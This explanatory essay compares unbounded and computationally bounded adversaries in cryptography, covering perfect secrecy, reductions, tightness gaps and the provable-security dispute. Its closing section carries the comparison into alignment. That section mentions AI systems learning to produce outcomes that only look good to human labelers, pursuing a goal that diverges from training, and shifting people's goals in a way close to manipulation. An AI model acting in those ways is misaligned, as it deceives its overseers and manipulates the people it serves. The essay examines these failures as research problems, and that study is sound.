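# Unbounded and computationally bounded adversaries, and bounded-optimizer versions of alignment concepts

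## What is the difference between security against any adversary and security against an efficient one?

Cryptography has two standards of security. Information-theoretic security holds against an adversary with unlimited computing power. Computational security holds only against efficient adversaries, roughly those that finish in a reasonable time, and it usually depends on the unproved assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. A similar choice arises in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. There the adversary's counterpart is an optimizer, which is any process that searches for options scoring highly on some measure. Under Goodhart's law, a proxy (a measurable stand-in for what people want) tends to stop tracking its target once somebody optimizes it. A researcher who proposes a definition of "no leak", "rational belief" or "safe behaviour"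 has to decide whether it must hold against any optimizer or only against optimizers of limited power.

### The security game

Cryptographers define security with a game between a challenger, which runs the system as its designer intended, and an adversary, which is an algorithm that tries to win. In the usual game for encryption, the adversary picks two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁. The challenger flips a coin to decide which one to encrypt and gives the adversary the result, called the ciphertext. The adversary then outputs 0 or 1 as its guess about which message was encrypted.

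Blind guessing is right half the time, so the raw success rate is not very informative. What matters is the advantage, which measures how much better than guessing an adversary A does:

Adv(A) = | Pr[A outputs 1 when m₁ went in] − Pr[A outputs 1 when m₀ went in] |

An adversary that guesses blindly has advantage 0, and one that is always right has advantage 1. The definition lets the adversary choose the messages because a real eavesdropper often knows that a message is either "buy" or "sell", and a cipher that fails for just that pair would not protect a stockbroker.

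Security is then a claim of the form "for every adversary A in this class, Adv(A) is at most ε". Because the claim covers every adversary in the class, the designer doesn't have to list the possible attacks or guess which one somebody will try. Testing alone can't establish the claim, since a cipher that has resisted a thousand attacks has been tested against only a thousand of the infinitely many adversaries in the class. Under the information-theoretic standard, the class contains every function from ciphertexts to guesses, including functions that no computer could evaluate, while under the computational standard it contains only efficient algorithms.

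"Unlimited" here refers only to computing power. However fast the adversary is, it never sees the challenger's coin or the secret key. The rules of the game separately define what it may see and request. In some games it only listens, while in others it may also request decryptions of other ciphertexts. Many schemes that are secure in the first kind of game are insecure in the second.

Efficiency is hard to define for a key of one fixed length, because every attack then takes some fixed number of steps and there is no sharp line between few and many. Cryptographers therefore define a family of systems, one for each value of a security parameter n, which is typically the key length in bits. An adversary is efficient if its running time stays below some polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰. An advantage is negligible if, for every positive polynomial p, it is below 1/p(n) once n is large enough.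 For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n¹⁰⁰ is not. Under these definitions, an efficient attack repeated a polynomial number of times is still efficient, and a negligible chance of success is still negligible after that many tries.

### Perfect secrecy and its price

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out the unlimited standard in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). Write M for the message, K for the key and C for the ciphertext, all treated as random. A cipher has perfect secrecy if, for every message m and every ciphertext c that can occur,

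Pr[M = m | C = c] = Pr[M = m].

An eavesdropper who thought there was a 30% chance of "buy" before seeing the ciphertext should still think 30% afterwards. The formula can leave out the adversary and its running time because, if the ciphertext has the same distribution whichever message was encrypted, no function of the ciphertext can do better than guessing. Every adversary therefore has advantage exactly 0.

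The one-time pad meets this standard. The sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message, and the sender combines the two bit by bit with exclusive-or (written ⊕), which gives 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. For example, the message 1011 with the key 0110 gives the ciphertext 1101. For any n-bit message m and ciphertext c, exactly one key turns m into c, namely m ⊕ c, and that key has probability 2⁻ⁿ. So Pr[C = c | M = m] = 2⁻ⁿ for every m, and by Bayes' rule, seeing the ciphertext doesn't change the probability of any message. An eavesdropper who tries all sixteen keys on 1101 gets all sixteen four-bit messages, each exactly once. More computing power doesn't help because the ciphertext contains no information about which of them was sent.

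The key can safely encrypt only one message. If the sender uses it twice, anyone with both ciphertexts can XOR them to cancel the key: c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂. If both messages are in English, the result is often enough to recover them.

Is there a cleverer cipher with a shorter key? Shannon showed that there isn't. The argument uses entropy, H, the average number of bits needed to specify a random quantity. Perfect secrecy means that the ciphertext leaves the entropy of the message where it was, so H(M | C) = H(M). Correct decryption means that key and ciphertext together fix the message, so H(M | K, C) = 0. Then

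H(M) = H(M | C) ≤ H(M, K | C) = H(K | C) + H(M | K, C) = H(K | C) ≤ H(K).

The key must carry at least as much entropy as the message. In the counting version of the argument, an eavesdropper decrypts a ciphertext under every key. If there are fewer keys than messages, some messages never appear, and the eavesdropper can rule them out.

Tolerating a small error, say an advantage of 0.001 instead of 0, barely helps to shorten the key. Suppose messages have n bits and keys have only n − 1. Any ciphertext then decrypts to at most half of the possible messages. Fix m₁ and choose m₀ at random. If m₀ is encrypted, it is always among the possible decryptions of the ciphertext. If m₁ is encrypted, m₀ is among them with probability at most 1/2. An unbounded adversary can check whether m₀ is among them, so it has an advantage of at least 1/2 for some pair of messages. Shortening the key by one bit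 therefore turns a perfect guarantee into a poor one, and anyone who wants short keys has to relax something other than the error.

### Secrecy from an efficient eavesdropper

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali required security only against efficient adversaries. In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1982), they sought a cipher whose ciphertext gives such an adversary no information about the message, and they published the full theory in *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984). They started from public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a published key but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt. The schemes of the time relied on trapdoor functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret.

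Encrypting with a function that is hard to reverse gives only a weak guarantee of secrecy. The function can be hard to reverse on random numbers but easy to reverse on the numbers that stand for English sentences. It can also hide the message as a whole but reveal parts of it. For example, recovering x from gˣ mod p, for a large prime p and a suitable g, appears to be hard, but there is a quick test for whether x is even. In mental poker, a card game played over the telephone, one leaked bit like this could tell a player the colour of an opponent's card.

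Their replacement is semantic security, which requires that an efficient adversary can work out nothing about the message from the ciphertext that it couldn't have worked out without it. Goldwasser and Micali made this precise by comparing two guessing games. In the first, the challenger draws a message m at random, and the adversary has to guess some fact f(m) about it without seeing the ciphertext. The best strategy is to name the most likely value. In the second, the adversary chooses the function f after seeing the public key, and gets the ciphertext before it guesses. The system is semantically secure if, for any distribution of messages, no efficient adversary does noticeably better in the second game than the best strategy does in the first. The function f can be anything, even one that no computer can evaluate, such as whether the message, read as a computer program, ever halts.

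They also gave a definition closer to the game above, which they called polynomial security. An efficient "message-finder" looks for two messages, and an efficient "line-tapper" tries to tell their encryptions apart. Pairs that the line-tapper can tell apart may well exist, but the definition only requires that no efficient message-finder can find them. This is weaker than Shannon's definition, under which no such pairs can exist. Goldwasser and Micali proved that polynomial security implies semantic security, and later researchers proved the converse for slightly adjusted definitions. Cryptographers now mostly work with the two-message game and treat semantic security as a consequence of it.

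Public-key encryption therefore has to be random. If it were deterministic, the adversary could encrypt both candidate messages with the public key and see which result matches the ciphertext. In Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, the public key is a number n, the product of two secret primes, together with a number y that is not a square modulo n but passes the easy tests for being one. The sender picks a random x and transmits x² mod n to send a 0, or yx² mod n to send a 1. The receiver knows the primes and can quickly tell squares from non-squares. This seems to be hard for anyone else, and the scheme's security depends on that difficulty, since a proof shows how to turn any successful eavesdropping method into a method for recognising squares.

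Behind both standards is a question about two probability distributions X and Y: how well can an algorithm D tell a sample of one from a sample of the other? The statistical distance between them is

Δ(X, Y) = ½ Σ |Pr[X = z] − Pr[Y = z]|,

with the sum running over all outcomes z. The same number is the largest value of |Pr[D(X) = 1] − Pr[D(Y) = 1]| over all functions D whatever. The best D simply answers 1 on every outcome that is likelier under X than under Y, and never mind how long it takes to work out which outcomes those are. Two families of distributions, indexed by n, are statistically indistinguishable if this distance is negligible. They are computationally indistinguishable if |Pr[D(X) = 1] − Pr[D(Y) = 1]| is negligible for every efficient D. The formula is the same in both cases and only the range of D changes. Statistical indistinguishability implies the computational kind, and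 the converse can fail about as badly as anything can.

### Stretching 128 bits to a million

A pseudorandom generator is an efficient algorithm that stretches a short random key into a long string, which efficient adversaries can't distinguish from a truly random one. If a generator G stretches a 128-bit key K into a million bits, the sender can encrypt a million-bit message by using G(K) in place of a one-time pad.

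The output of G is statistically far from random. There are 2¹²⁸ keys, so G produces at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length. An unlimited adversary can test whether a string came from G by trying every key. If it did, the search always succeeds. If the string is truly random, the search succeeds with probability at most 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁸⁷², so the adversary's advantage is almost exactly 1. The same search breaks the cipher. Trying every key on an encrypted English text gives 2¹²⁸ candidate messages, and almost certainly only one of them is readable. Against the one-time pad, the search would find every readable text of the right length, with no way to tell which one the sender meant.

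However, a machine that tests 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds to try all 2¹²⁸ keys (about 3.4 × 10³⁸). That is roughly 10¹³ years, or nearly eight hundred times the age of the universe. An adversary who stops after one year has tested about one key in ten trillion and has an advantage of about 10⁻¹³. The computational standard has to allow a small advantage because anyone can guess a single key and be right with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. Requiring an advantage of exactly 0 would bring back Shannon's bound.

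These figures cover only key search, not attacks that exploit the structure of G. The claim that no fast attack of that kind exists is an assumption. Knowing that an attack runs in polynomial time also tells us little about how long it takes at a fixed size. At n = 128, an attack taking n¹⁹ steps counts as efficient but is slower than trying all 2¹²⁸ keys, since 128¹⁹ = 2¹³³, while one taking n⁵ steps would finish quickly. For real systems, cryptographers therefore prefer concrete statements, such as "no attack using fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ steps has an advantage above 2⁻²⁰", and use the asymptotic definitions for theory.

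### What each standard allows

Shannon's bound means that a short key can securely encrypt a long message only under the computational standard. Public-key encryption also requires that standard, because anyone can encrypt with the published key. An unlimited eavesdropper can encrypt every possible message with every possible sequence of random bits until the intercepted ciphertext appears, and because decryption must be correct, only one message can produce it. Digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key, are also insecure against an unlimited forger, who can try signatures until one passes the check. Most internet security needs at least one of these tools, which is a large part of why cryptographers accepted the weaker standard.

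A fair amount of cryptography needs no hardness assumption. In Adi Shamir's secret-sharing scheme, a dealer splits a secret s among several people so that any t of them can recover it and any t − 1 learn nothing about it. The dealer picks a random polynomial f of degree at most t − 1, over the integers modulo a prime, with f(0) = s, and gives person i the value f(i). Any t values determine the polynomial and therefore the secret. With only t − 1 values, exactly one polynomial matches those values and each possible secret, so every secret remains as likely as it was before, however much computing power the adversary has.

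One-time authentication is also secure against an unbounded adversary. It lets the receiver detect an altered message but doesn't keep the message secret. The sender and receiver share two random numbers a and b modulo a prime p, and the sender attaches the tag am + b mod p to a message m. An attacker who sees one message with its tag can narrow the pair (a, b) down to p possibilities, all equally likely. Each of these gives a different tag for any other message, so a forgery succeeds with probability 1/p, however much computing the attacker does. If p is a little above 2¹²⁸, that is about the chance of guessing a 128-bit key. As with the one-time pad, each key is safe for only one message, because the tags of two different messages reveal a and b.

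Shannon's bound also doesn't apply to authentication, because it is about secrecy. If the sender cuts a million-bit message into 7,813 blocks of 128 bits and uses them as the coefficients of a polynomial in a, with b added at the end, the chance of a forgery of the same length rises only to about 2⁻¹¹⁵. The key is still the same two numbers, a little over 256 bits in total. Working out each case was the only way to learn that security against an unlimited adversary requires a key at least as long as the message for secrecy but only a short key for detecting tampering.

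Information-theoretic security is usually also called "unconditional", which is slightly misleading because schemes that have it still depend on conditions, though not computational ones. Secret sharing fails if t people collude. Aaron Wyner showed in 1975 that two people can communicate in secret without sharing a key if the eavesdropper's line is noisier than theirs, so secrecy depends on a fact about the physical channel instead of an assumption about computing.

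### Why P ≠ NP is necessary and may not be enough

P is the class of problems that an efficient algorithm can solve, and NP is the class of problems for which an efficient algorithm can check a proposed solution. As of early December 2026, no one has proved whether the two are equal.

If P = NP, there are no pseudorandom generators. Consider the question of whether a generator G stretches some key with certain starting bits to a given string z. Anyone who holds such a key can verify it by running G once, so the question is in NP, and if P = NP, an efficient algorithm answers it. With no starting bits specified, the answer is enough to distinguish the output of G from random strings. Fixing the bits one at a time recovers the whole key in about n questions, where n is the key's length. Similar arguments rule out secure public-key encryption and signatures, but the one-time pad, secret sharing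 and one-time authentication would remain secure. A proof that even one pseudorandom generator exists would therefore also prove P ≠ NP, which is why every computationally secure system of this kind in use depends on an unproved assumption.

P ≠ NP is not known to be enough for secure cryptography, though newcomers tend to assume it is. P ≠ NP means that for some problems in NP, every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs. Those inputs could be extremely rare, or nobody might know how to produce them. A cryptographer needs a problem that is hard on nearly every randomly chosen instance, and must be able to generate each instance together with its solution, which the legitimate user keeps as the key. This is called a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse on a random input. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate. Pseudorandom generators exist exactly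 when one-way functions do, and nobody has derived one-way functions from P ≠ NP. Public-key encryption seems to need more than one-way functions. According to *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* (benwr, 2026), basically no problems have been proved to be easy to pose and difficult to solve in the way cryptography needs.

Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, points out in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that even if P ≠ NP, ordinary solvers and neural networks could still do well on the instances people care about. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, quote a former cryptographer at NIST, the US standards institute, who similarly says that a proof of P = NP would make almost all cryptography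 breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice.

In 1984 Goldwasser and Micali complained that complexity theory had not proved even a nonlinear lower bound for one natural problem among the hardest in NP. The biggest advance since then came on 23 November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that circuits made of additions and multiplications need more than polynomially many gates to compute the permanent, a quantity that looks much like the determinant of a matrix. The proven bound is still far below exponential. An attacker's program can do much more with bits than add and multiply, so the theorem doesn't prove any cipher secure.

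Experts disagree about how close a proof of P ≠ NP is. Fortnow doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime, by human or machine, while Aaronson, as Basu and Sabin report, now thinks one is not far away. A proof would rule out one way cryptographers could be wrong, which is that P = NP, but they would still need to assume that one-way functions exist.

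## How does a reduction prove security from a hardness assumption?

A reduction connects the assumption that a problem is hard to the security of a particular system. It is a procedure that turns any successful attack on the system into a solution of the problem, so if nobody can solve the problem efficiently, nobody can attack the system efficiently either. The cipher that XORs a message with the output of a pseudorandom generator has one of the shortest reductions in cryptography.

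### From an attacker to a distinguisher

The sender encrypts m as m ⊕ G(s), where G is the generator and s is a short random key used for only one message. The theorem is that if G is pseudorandom, no efficient attacker can win the two-message game noticeably more often than by guessing.

Suppose an attacker A guesses the encrypted message with probability 1/2 + ε. The program D below uses A to test G. D receives a string r and has to decide whether r came from G or from fair coin flips.

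1. D starts A and waits for it to choose two messages, m₀ and m₁.
2. D flips a coin b and computes c = m_b ⊕ r.
3. D gives c to A and receives A's guess b′.
4. D outputs 1, meaning "r came from G", if b′ = b. Otherwise it outputs 0.

If r came from G, then c is exactly what a real sender would transmit. A is playing the real game, so it is right with probability 1/2 + ε, and D outputs 1 with the same probability. If r is truly random, then c is a one-time-pad encryption. It has the same distribution for both messages, so A is right with probability exactly 1/2, however clever or fast it is. Therefore

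Pr[D outputs 1 | r came from G] − Pr[D outputs 1 | r is random] = (1/2 + ε) − 1/2 = ε.

D takes only as long as A, plus a coin flip and one XOR. So if no program running for 2⁸⁰ steps can distinguish the output of G with an advantage above 2⁻⁴⁰, then no attacker running for slightly fewer steps can guess the message with probability above 1/2 + 2⁻⁴⁰. (Under the earlier definition of advantage, which compares A's behaviour on the two messages, A's advantage is 2ε, so the reduction loses a factor of two.)

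D runs A without relying on how A works internally, so the same four steps work whether A exploits a known weakness of G or uses a method nobody has thought of yet.

The converse also holds for this cipher, because an attacker who can distinguish the output of G from a random string can break it. The attacker chooses a string of zeros as m₀ and a random string as m₁, so the ciphertext is G(s) in one case and a random string in the other. The cipher is therefore secure exactly when G is pseudorandom, and the designer has assumed no more than necessary. Many reductions run in only one direction, so someone could refute the assumption without breaking the system.

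### The cost of a billion steps

Designers often build a generator with long output by repeating one with short output. Let g take a random n-bit state and produce a new n-bit state and a block of output. Running g for q rounds gives q blocks. Suppose a program can distinguish the sequence of q blocks from q random blocks with advantage ε. Does it follow that g itself is weak?

The hybrid argument shows that it does, at a price. Let Hᵢ be a sequence whose first i blocks are random and whose other blocks come from running g from a fresh random state. H₀ is then the real output and H_q is entirely random. Write pᵢ for the probability that the program outputs 1 on Hᵢ. The total gap is the sum of the gaps between neighbours:

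p₀ − p_q = (p₀ − p₁) + (p₁ − p₂) + … + (p_{q−1} − p_q).

The reduction tests whether a string z came from g. It picks a round i at random, writes down i − 1 random blocks, uses z as the result of round i, and runs g for the remaining rounds. If z came from g, this produces Hᵢ₋₁, and if z is random, it produces Hᵢ. Averaged over the choice of i, the test has advantage ε/q. Shoup (2006) is a tutorial on the more general technique of organising a proof as a sequence of games, each slightly different from the last.

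So the advantage against the whole output is at most q times the best advantage against one round. With q = 2³⁰, about a billion, and a limit of 2⁻⁸⁰ for each round, the proof gives a bound of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵ instead of one in 10²⁴. A designer who wants 2⁻⁸⁰ for the whole output has to assume 2⁻¹¹⁰ for each round. There may be no attack that gains the factor of 2³⁰, but the proof doesn't rule one out.

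Asymptotic security ignores this loss, because a polynomial number of rounds times a negligible advantage is still negligible. Concrete security measures it as a tightness gap. If an attacker takes time T and succeeds with probability ε, and the reduction then solves the hard problem in time T′ with probability ε′, the gap is T′ε/(Tε′), which is about 2³⁰ here.

Large gaps can make a theorem useless at practical sizes. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) discusses the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, which repeatedly squares a number modulo n, a product of two primes, and outputs a few bits each time. An asymptotic theorem shows that, if factoring is hard, it is safe to output on the order of log log n bits per squaring. Some people took this to allow 9 bits per squaring for a 768-bit modulus. At those sizes, one of the two best concrete theorems guarantees security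 only against adversaries whose running time is below a huge negative number, and the other only against adversaries that run for a tiny fraction of one step.

It isn't obvious what a designer should do about a loose reduction. Suppose a reduction turns an attack taking time T into a solution to the hard problem taking time T². If the hard problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps, the proof only guarantees that an attack takes at least 2⁶⁴. Damgård points out in *A "proof-reading" of some issues in cryptography* (2007) that this doesn't show the system needs a longer key, since a tighter proof may exist that nobody has found. On the other hand, Koblitz and Menezes describe a signature scheme, MQDSS, whose designers had an asymptotic reduction and chose key sizes for 128-bit security based on the fastest known attacks on the underlying problem. Other researchers then found a way to forge a signature in 2⁹⁵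 operations, even though the reduction was correct.

A concrete bound can also fail because nobody can run the reduction. In Mihir Bellare's 2006 proof for HMAC, a widely used method of authenticating messages, the reduction needs a pair of messages that maximises a certain probability. Such a pair exists, but nobody knows how to find it. The assumption therefore has to hold even against attackers who are given equally useful strings without having to find them, and those attackers have better methods than guessing the key. When Koblitz and Menezes redid the calculation for a close relative of HMAC with the hash function SHA-1, the guarantee fell from about 2⁶⁰ queries to at most 2³⁰. The hybrid argument avoids this problem by picking the round at random, so nobody has to know which round is weak.

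### What makes an assumption worth making

A reduction shows that a system is secure if an assumption holds, which helps only if the assumption is easier to judge than the system's security. In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), Naor imagines a cryptographer who presents a new signature scheme based on the assumption that someone who has seen many valid signatures still can't produce a new one. Her colleague wonders whether this is any weaker than assuming the scheme is secure.

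Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, argues that simple assumptions are easier to evaluate because people have reliable intuitions about them. His example is the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a sceptic that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. If one-way functions exist, so do zero-knowledge proofs for hard problems. Intuition suggests that such proofs are impossible, but one-way functions are much easier to believe in, since everyone knows of processes that seem hard to reverse.

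Naor's own test is whether an assumption is falsifiable. If it is false, could somebody demonstrate this by solving a public challenge? He sorts assumptions by how much work the challenge takes to set and check, where ε is the success probability that the assumption rules out:

- An assumption is *efficiently falsifiable* if the work grows only with log(1/ε). The hardness of factoring is an example. A referee publishes a suitable challenge and checks the answer by multiplying.
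- It is *falsifiable* if the work may grow with 1/ε. "G is a pseudorandom generator" belongs here. The referee publishes many pairs of strings, each with one random string and one output of G, and the solver has to sort noticeably more than half of them correctly. With ε = 2⁻²⁰, this takes on the order of a trillion pairs, and the referee has to keep the answers secret.
- It is *somewhat falsifiable* if the referee may have to run the solver's program. The security of most encryption schemes is of this kind, because the attacker chooses messages as it goes along.

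The reduction for the XOR cipher therefore replaces a claim about an interactive attack with a claim about fixed lists of strings.

Some assumptions fit none of these classes. Given g and h = gˣ modulo a prime, with x secret, one can produce a pair (gᶻ, hᶻ) by picking z and raising both numbers to that power. The "knowledge of exponent" assumption is that this is the only way. More precisely, for every program that produces such pairs, there is another that produces them together with z. To refute the assumption, a critic would have to show that some program produces such pairs but has no counterpart that also produces z, and no public contest could settle that.

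A falsifiable assumption can still be false, and Naor acknowledges that his classification ignores how long people have tried to break an assumption. That history matters a great deal. Koblitz and Menezes list more than ten assumptions that turned out to be false or much weaker than their proposers thought. In one case, designers based an encryption scheme on a new problem about quadratic equations and claimed at least 80-bit security for two sets of parameters. Attackers recovered the secret keys in 5 and 30 minutes. Koblitz and Menezes also think researchers have little reason to study an odd problem that appears in a single proof. If the reduction runs in only one direction, the designers can respond to a solution by publishing a new proof from a slightly different assumption. An assumption may therefore go unbroken for ten years because nobody has tried to break it.

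### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Assumptions also depend on one another. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) describes five possible worlds that differ in which kinds of hard problem exist. Each was consistent with what researchers knew at the time.

| World | What is true there | Cryptography based on hardness |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | None |
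| Heuristica | NP problems have hard instances, but finding them is itself hard | Practically none |
| Pessiland | Hard instances are easy to generate, but not together with their solutions | No known use for the hard problems |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography doesn't | Pseudorandom generators, shared-key encryption, signatures |
| Cryptomania | Strangers can agree on a secret over a public channel | All of the above and public-key encryption |

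Impagliazzo explains these five worlds with a story about Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Gauss by setting a problem that Gauss can't solve and then presenting the answer. In Algorithmica Grouse can't do this, because Gauss can turn any method of checking an answer into a method of finding it. In Heuristica, Grouse might need a week to find a problem that would occupy Gauss for more than a day. In Pessiland he can easily stump Gauss, but he doesn't know the answer either. In Minicrypt he succeeds by picking x, computing f(x) for a one-way function f, and asking Gauss for an input that gives this output. In Cryptomania, he and a favourite student can talk in front of the whole class and end up with a problem that both of them can solve but Gauss can't.

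The theorem about the XOR cipher is true in all five worlds, but a generator to use it with exists only in Minicrypt and Cryptomania. To show that we live in Cryptomania, we would have to prove that some particular method of agreeing on a secret is secure.

Impagliazzo called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". Every public-key system then believed secure relied on factoring or a few closely related problems. People trusted these systems because twenty years of research had produced no fast algorithm for the problems, but the known algorithms had improved enormously in that time. Peter Shor had also just shown that a quantum computer could solve these problems efficiently. Cryptographers have since developed alternatives, notably systems that rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A well-known reduction for these systems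 goes from the hardest instances of a lattice problem to average ones, but according to Koblitz and Menezes, its tightness gap is 2⁵⁰⁴ for one reasonable choice of parameters. An attack taking 2¹²⁸ steps would then give an algorithm for the hardest instances taking 2⁶³² steps, which is too slow to be much of a breakthrough.

### What a correct proof leaves open

If the assumption is false, the theorem is still true but gives no reason to trust the system. The proof also covers only the game and the version of the system that it specifies.

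A security proof for Bluetooth, the short-range wireless standard, for example, did not match the real system. Two devices that want to share a key send each other points on an elliptic curve, each with an x and a y coordinate. Both then display a six-digit number, and the owner checks that the numbers agree. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a proof that this method is secure. He treated each point as a single object and assumed that the six digits depended on all of it, but in real devices they depended only on x. In 2018 Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed that an intruder could replace both y coordinates with 0 in transit. The displayed numbers still agreed, and a quarter of the time both devices ended up with the key 0, which the intruder knew.

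The history of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, shows how hard it is to choose the right game. In 2001, Hugo Krawczyk proved that the way TLS combined encryption with authentication was secure, but his model left out padding, the filler that brings a message up to a fixed length. Two years later, attackers recovered parts of messages by finding out whether the recipient had rejected an altered ciphertext for bad padding or for a bad authentication tag. The designers changed the protocol, and other researchers proved the new version secure, assuming that a recipient never reveals why it rejects a message. In 2013, a timing attack showed that this assumption did not hold in practice.

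Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. An error in the proof for OAEP, a method of preparing messages for RSA encryption, went unnoticed for seven years. OCB2, an encryption scheme published with a security proof in 2004, became an international standard in 2009, and practical attacks on it appeared in 2018.

### The dispute over "provable security"

Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes began a long argument about such proofs. In *Another look at "provable security"* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2007), they wrote that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography and frequently leads to confusing and misleading papers. Koblitz repeated the criticism for a wider audience of mathematicians in *The uneasy relationship between mathematics and cryptography* (Koblitz, 2007), which drew angry letters from several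 prominent theorists.

Katz's reply, *The Koblitz Controversy* (2007), rejected the conclusions of the earlier papers but found some of their points valid. Barak's reply, *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS* (2007), agreed that cryptography might have somewhat more "crazy" assumptions and incorrect proofs than other areas of mathematics, and blamed this on the field's youth. Barak thought the real difficulty was modeling attacks correctly, which designers face even if they skip the proof. The name is also disputed. Damgård prefers "security reduction", and Goldreich calls "provable security" inappropriate.

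Damgård's best argument is that even a loose reduction rules out attacks that avoid solving the underlying hard problem. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an older standard for RSA encryption by sending altered ciphertexts and observing the error messages, without having to invert the RSA function. A reduction from inverting RSA would have turned any such attack into a method of inverting RSA, so the designers would have known that no such attack existed unless RSA itself was weak. I find no answer to this argument in the critics' work, but it applies only to attacks that the model includes.

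 In 2001 James Manger attacked a version of OAEP, which did have a proof, through error messages and timing that the model left out.

Goldreich bases his argument on how attackers behave. They act after the designer has finished and look for whatever the designer didn't expect, so the designer's intuition about what is safe is unreliable. When a system with a security proof fails, he usually blames the definition of security. For example, one early definition of secure encryption required only that an attacker couldn't find the key. A "cipher" that ignores its key and sends the message unchanged meets that definition.

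Koblitz and Menezes answer that cryptographers can't both treat proofs as the best evidence of security and treat errors in them as minor. They value proofs for enforcing precision and ruling out some types of attack. But they want cryptographers to stop using the word "proof" in assurances to the public, and to rely more on attempts to break systems and on sound engineering.

The two sides disagree about what to do when intuition is strong but there is no proof. Damgård gives the example of an attacker who records all the encrypted traffic on a network and then breaks into some of the computers one by one, choosing each after reading what was on the last. It seems obvious that the attacker learns only the messages sent to those computers, but nobody could prove this from the standard definition of secure encryption. A special kind of encryption allows a proof, but it needs extra interaction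 and new keys for every message. Practitioners used ordinary encryption anyway, which Damgård considered reasonable as long as they understood the risk. In 2012 Bellare and colleagues showed that the intuition is wrong in general, because some encryption schemes meet the standard definition but not a natural definition of security against this kind of attack.

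## Why would an alignment concept need to hold against unlimited optimization?

Cryptographers accepted the computational standard because the stronger one would have ruled out short keys and public-key encryption. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wants alignment definitions to come closer to the stronger standard. His essay *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) defends research on questions that sound like philosophy, such as what a goal is. Using the example of a radio leak, he argues that alignment needs definitions that keep their meaning however hard somebody optimizes against them, and that such definitions exist.

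### A leak that correlation misses

Engineers build a device that handles secrets and gives off a faint radio signal, which they design to have zero correlation with the secrets. Later, an adversary recovers information about the secrets from more complicated statistics of the signal. Zero correlation was a proxy for "no leak", and it failed once someone worked to get around it.

The failure can be total. Suppose the secret S is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If S = 0, the signal X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and if S = 1, it is +2 or −2. The average signal is 0 in both cases, so the covariance is

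E[SX] − E[S]·E[X] = 0 − ½ · 0 = 0,

and the correlation is 0 too. But anyone who ignores the sign can read off S. The mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another, is

I(S; X) = H(S) − H(S | X) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit,

which is everything there was to leak.

The engineers might also require zero correlation between S and X². They could then build a device that still sends ±1 if S = 0, but if S = 1 sends 0 half the time and +√2 or −√2 a quarter of the time each. The signal now has mean 0 and mean square 1 in both cases, so it passes both tests. An observer can still tell the two cases apart every time. The mean fourth power, for example, is 1 if S = 0 and 2 if S = 1. Each new test blocks one way of processing the signal, but the adversary can choose another.

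Zero mutual information between S and X blocks all of them. It holds exactly when S and X are independent, so no function of X is correlated with any function of S. Shannon's perfect secrecy is the same condition applied to a message and its ciphertext. The condition rules out even a signal that carries a long secret encrypted under a short key, although no efficient observer could use that signal.

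Wentworth calls a definition like this a "true name", meaning a mathematical formulation robust enough to keep working as intended under a lot of optimization. He first wrote "precise" but changed it to "robust" after a reader objected. The objection was sound, since zero correlation is just as precise as zero mutual information. His test is to show, by proof and by experiment, that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

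He wants true names because training an AI on human judgments can go wrong in two ways. In the first, people label some bad outcomes "good", and the AI learns to produce outcomes that look good to them. In the second, the labels are right, but the AI learns a different goal that happens to agree with them during training. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans invented condoms. In both cases the results look fine until the AI optimizes hard. A true name for human values would help with the first problem, and so might one for "corrigibility", roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it. For the second, researchers would need definitions of "goal" and "optimizer" good enough to inspect a trained system and find its goal.

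People sometimes find robust solutions without a formal definition. In an old story, a Soviet factory paid by the number of nails made tiny useless ones, and when paid by weight it made huge ones. Competitive markets and reputations solved that problem long before economists had a mathematical theory of either. Wentworth also says that the one-time pad was intuitively secure long before anyone could prove it. But people got markets and encryption wrong many times, often disastrously, and he doubts that alignment will allow as many attempts.

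A successful definition in information theory is only weak evidence that "human values" or "manipulation" can be defined successfully too. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) describes a difficulty that doesn't arise in the radio example. An AI that helps people achieve their goals can also change those goals, and it is very hard to draw a principled line between counseling people and brainwashing them. This problem was unsolved as of May 2026.

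### Does the leak have to be exactly zero?

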